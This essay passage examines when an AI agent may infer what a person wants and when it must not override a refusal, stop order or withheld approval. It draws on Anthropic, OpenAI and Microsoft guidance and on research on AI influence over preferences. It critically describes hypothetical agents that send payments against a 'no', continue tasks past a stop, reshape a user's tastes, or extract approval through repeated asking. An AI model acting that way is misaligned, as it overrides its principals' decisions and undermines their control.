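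Anthropic wants Claude to interpret everyday requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, but someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its content rewritten. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one in a user's program, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If it disagrees with how the user wants a bug fixed, it can object, but should then try to do it the user's way.

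Askell and colleagues base this on the user's right to make decisions about "things within their own life and purview". But they list that right among several considerations for Claude to balance, including the user's long-term wellbeing. In this part of the document, they appear to treat the owner's authority over her own bill more as a weighty consideration than as a fixed limit.

OpenAI addresses the conflict between stated and inferred preferences more directly in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI updated the spec on 29 October 2026, and a new section explains how models should use earlier conversations, stored memories and other context to understand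 what people want.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to premise 4. OpenAI warns against a model that follows only the letter of its instructions, and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its example is an angry email that the user might regret. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as "a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz summarizes this as telling people they are being foolish and then letting them go ahead.

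Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several principles would support anyway, so they give little guidance for difficult cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page code, still a draft, that Microsoft published in September 2026 and intends to apply to models developed from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code puts human control above a model's capability, independence and task completion. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

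All three companies want their models to accept being stopped, and Anthropic and OpenAI also want their models to look beyond the literal words of a request. None of the companies has published a formula for combining these two aims.

### Interpreting an instruction without overriding a refusal

An AI could use inference to interpret what a person has asked for, but never to override a refusal, a stop or a withheld approval. If the owner says "Pay the roofer", the agent can infer which roofer, account and invoice she means. If she says "Don't send it", her payment history may be a reason to mention the late fee, but not to send the money. If she doesn't answer a request for approval, the agent doesn't have her approval, however likely it thinks it is that she would have said yes.

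The rule treats permission and refusal differently for three reasons. People often approve things they haven't read, but their refusal is strong evidence that something is wrong. A refusal also usually leaves things as they are, so she can change her mind tomorrow, whereas she may never recover $900 that has left her account. Finally, an agent allowed to reinterpret a "no" can find a reading that permits almost any result it considers best.

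That last danger remains under the rule, because it can be hard to tell interpreting an instruction from overriding it. "Don't send it" might mean "don't send it today". The agent can reasonably consider that reading, but sending it tomorrow would mean doing what she forbade based on a guess, so it should ask her first. If she says "I meant until Friday", the agent can follow that new instruction instead of guessing.

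An order to stop also needs interpretation. A self-driving car that receives the order on a motorway should not brake in the middle lane, and an agent halfway through moving money between two accounts may have to complete the transfer or reverse it. In both cases, the system should reach a safe state as directly as possible and then do nothing more. It would be overriding the order if it continued its original task beyond what safety required.

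The toddler in the car is a harder objection, but the rule doesn't require the car to obey the child, because it protects only the refusals of people who have authority over the matter. The child's parents, the manufacturer and the law can settle who has that authority before the journey starts. Similarly, someone who has stolen the owner's phone can't give or withhold her approval. The rule does not allow an agent to treat a competent adult like the toddler because it disagrees with her answer.

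Refusals can also harm other people. The roofer loses money while the agent waits, though he can still take the owner to court. The objection is stronger when the harm is immediate and nobody else can prevent it. If someone who has no right to stop a patient's ventilator tells a hospital's system to stop it, the order has no authority. If a doctor who has that right gives the order and the system calculates that it is a mistake, the system should alert other staff at once. Letting the system disregard the doctor might save that patient, but it would also let the system disregard doctors when its calculation is wrong.

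The rule will therefore sometimes produce worse results than a perfectly calibrated machine would. In the earlier example that loss was 0.5 per payment, and people can reduce it by giving standing permissions. An owner who hates late fees can tell her agent to pay every bill under $200 unless she objects. She has then chosen what her silence about a $150 bill means, so the agent doesn't have to infer it.

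### A settled rule against a present impulse

The proposal is harder to apply when a person has given two conflicting instructions. Suppose the owner tells her agent on Sunday to hold any message she writes to a tradesman after 10 p.m. until 8 the next morning, even if she insists. At 11:40 on Thursday night, she finds a new stain on the ceiling, writes a message calling the roofer a thief, and tells the agent to send it immediately.

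Without the Sunday rule, OpenAI's example of the angry email would be a close precedent. The agent could suggest waiting, but would send the message if she still wanted to. Because she has already told the agent how to treat such messages, it does not have to predict that she will regret this one.

There is a case for following either instruction. On Sunday she was calm and thinking about this kind of situation. By Thursday she has learned about the new stain, and the decision is now hers to make. The timing of brain activity doesn't help choose between the two instructions, since both presumably began unconsciously.

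Under the most cautious extension of the proposal, an action goes ahead only if neither instruction forbids it. The Sunday rule forbids sending the message before eight, so the agent holds it. She loses a few hours and can still send it in the morning.

Suppose instead that on Sunday she tells the agent to move $200 into savings every month, even if she later asks it to stop. In March she tells it to stop. The agent should comply, because her present instruction forbids the action. An earlier rule can make the agent refuse a later request to act, but it can't override a later request to stop. This makes an AI agent a poor tool for people who want to force their future selves to save. They could use a fixed-term account, where a bank holds the money under terms that both sides signed. An agent that ignores a request to stop because of an earlier permission would be more dangerous than such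 an account, particularly as its record of that permission might be wrong and people often fail to notice when someone misreports their choices.

The owner also needs a way to cancel the Sunday rule. The rule is useless if she can cancel it at 11:40 on Thursday, but she loses the final say if she can never cancel it. A cancellation that takes effect the next morning would avoid both problems. The agent should also consider the rule's purpose. If her message is "Water is coming through the ceiling, please come now", a rule against angry messages was almost certainly not meant to delay it. The agent could offer to send the request for help at once and hold the accusation until morning.

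Some researchers would settle such conflicts by looking at how people judge the outcome afterwards. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a condition called reflective endorsement, which limits how much people may regret a course of events in hindsight. They acknowledge that people's judgment depends on when they are asked. The owner might be relieved on Friday that the message was delayed, but wish a year later that she had been blunter with the roofer from the start. The agent also has to act on Thursday night, when it can only predict what she will think at either time.

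### When the AI shapes the answer

An AI could respect every answer a person gives and still control the outcome by influencing the answers. Suppose a man currently gets 6 units of satisfaction from cooking dinner and 4 from a takeaway. An assistant that serves his current tastes would help him cook, which gives him 6. But if months of well-chosen suggestions would shift these figures to 3 and 7, an assistant designed to maximise his eventual satisfaction would do better by changing his tastes. He would approve each takeaway order, so the assistant would never need to override a refusal.

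Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should treat such changes as part of what an AI system does. In their model, a person's situation *x*, preferences *θ* and beliefs *b* at one moment help to determine the next:

(*x*, *θ*, *b*) next ~ P(*x*, *θ*, *b* now, *a*, *m*)

Here *a* is the AI's action, *m* is how it presents information and asks questions, and ~ means that chance also affects the result. The formula includes *m* because people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. An assistant can change what a man wants for dinner by listing the takeaway first, as well as by ordering food.

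They would let a system try to improve people's lives only within limits on how it may change them. Besides reflective endorsement, they propose that a system should:

- avoid setting people's immediate wants against their longer-term goals and values;
- keep its influence on their preferences small and gradual;
- not make their factual beliefs less accurate;
- preserve their future options when it is unsure what they want.

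The limit on influence restricts how far a person's preferences may move from what they would have been under some baseline, such as a much less active system. Suppose the man's interest in takeaways, on a scale of 0 to 100, would have been 40, 42 and 44 in three successive months. With the assistant, it is instead 40, 50 and 60. The gaps are 0, 8 and 16, which add up to 24. If designers allow a gap of at most 10 in any month and 20 in total, the assistant breaks both limits.

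Nobody can observe the 42 and the 44, because the man did use the assistant. A company could estimate them only as averages, by comparing people who have the assistant with similar people who don't. The choice of baseline is also a moral judgement. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI tutor should perhaps be compared with a human tutor, since teaching is supposed to change people. They add that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when their existing habits involve addiction or violence. Kanwal and Tran propose a framework but don't test it in an experiment, and they don't specify how large the limits should be.

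Still, the framework shows a weakness in relying on endorsement alone. If an AI has changed what a person values, the person may look back and approve because of that change. Reflective endorsement needs a separate limit on the AI's influence. Otherwise, a sufficiently persuasive AI could get people's endorsement by changing their values.

Evidence from real conversations suggests that approval is an unreliable safeguard. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study involving Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they might distort users' beliefs about reality, lead users to value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users had Claude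 write entire personal messages and appeared to send them word for word.

Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so training a model only to earn approval could make the problem worse. The study mainly measured potential harm from transcripts, so it can't show how many people's lives changed as a result. But one in a thousand conversations is a large number for a service with many millions of users.

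These results mean that, for an agent that must respect refusals, how it words its questions and how often it asks them matter nearly as much as whether it obeys the answers. Suppose the owner does not want to pay the roofer, but each time the agent asks, there is a 10 per cent chance that she taps "approve" by mistake or out of weariness. If it asks five times, the chance that she approves at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If she does, the roofer gets his $900 even though the agent has not overridden any refusal. The agent's designers can prevent this by letting it ask again only when it has something new to tell her.
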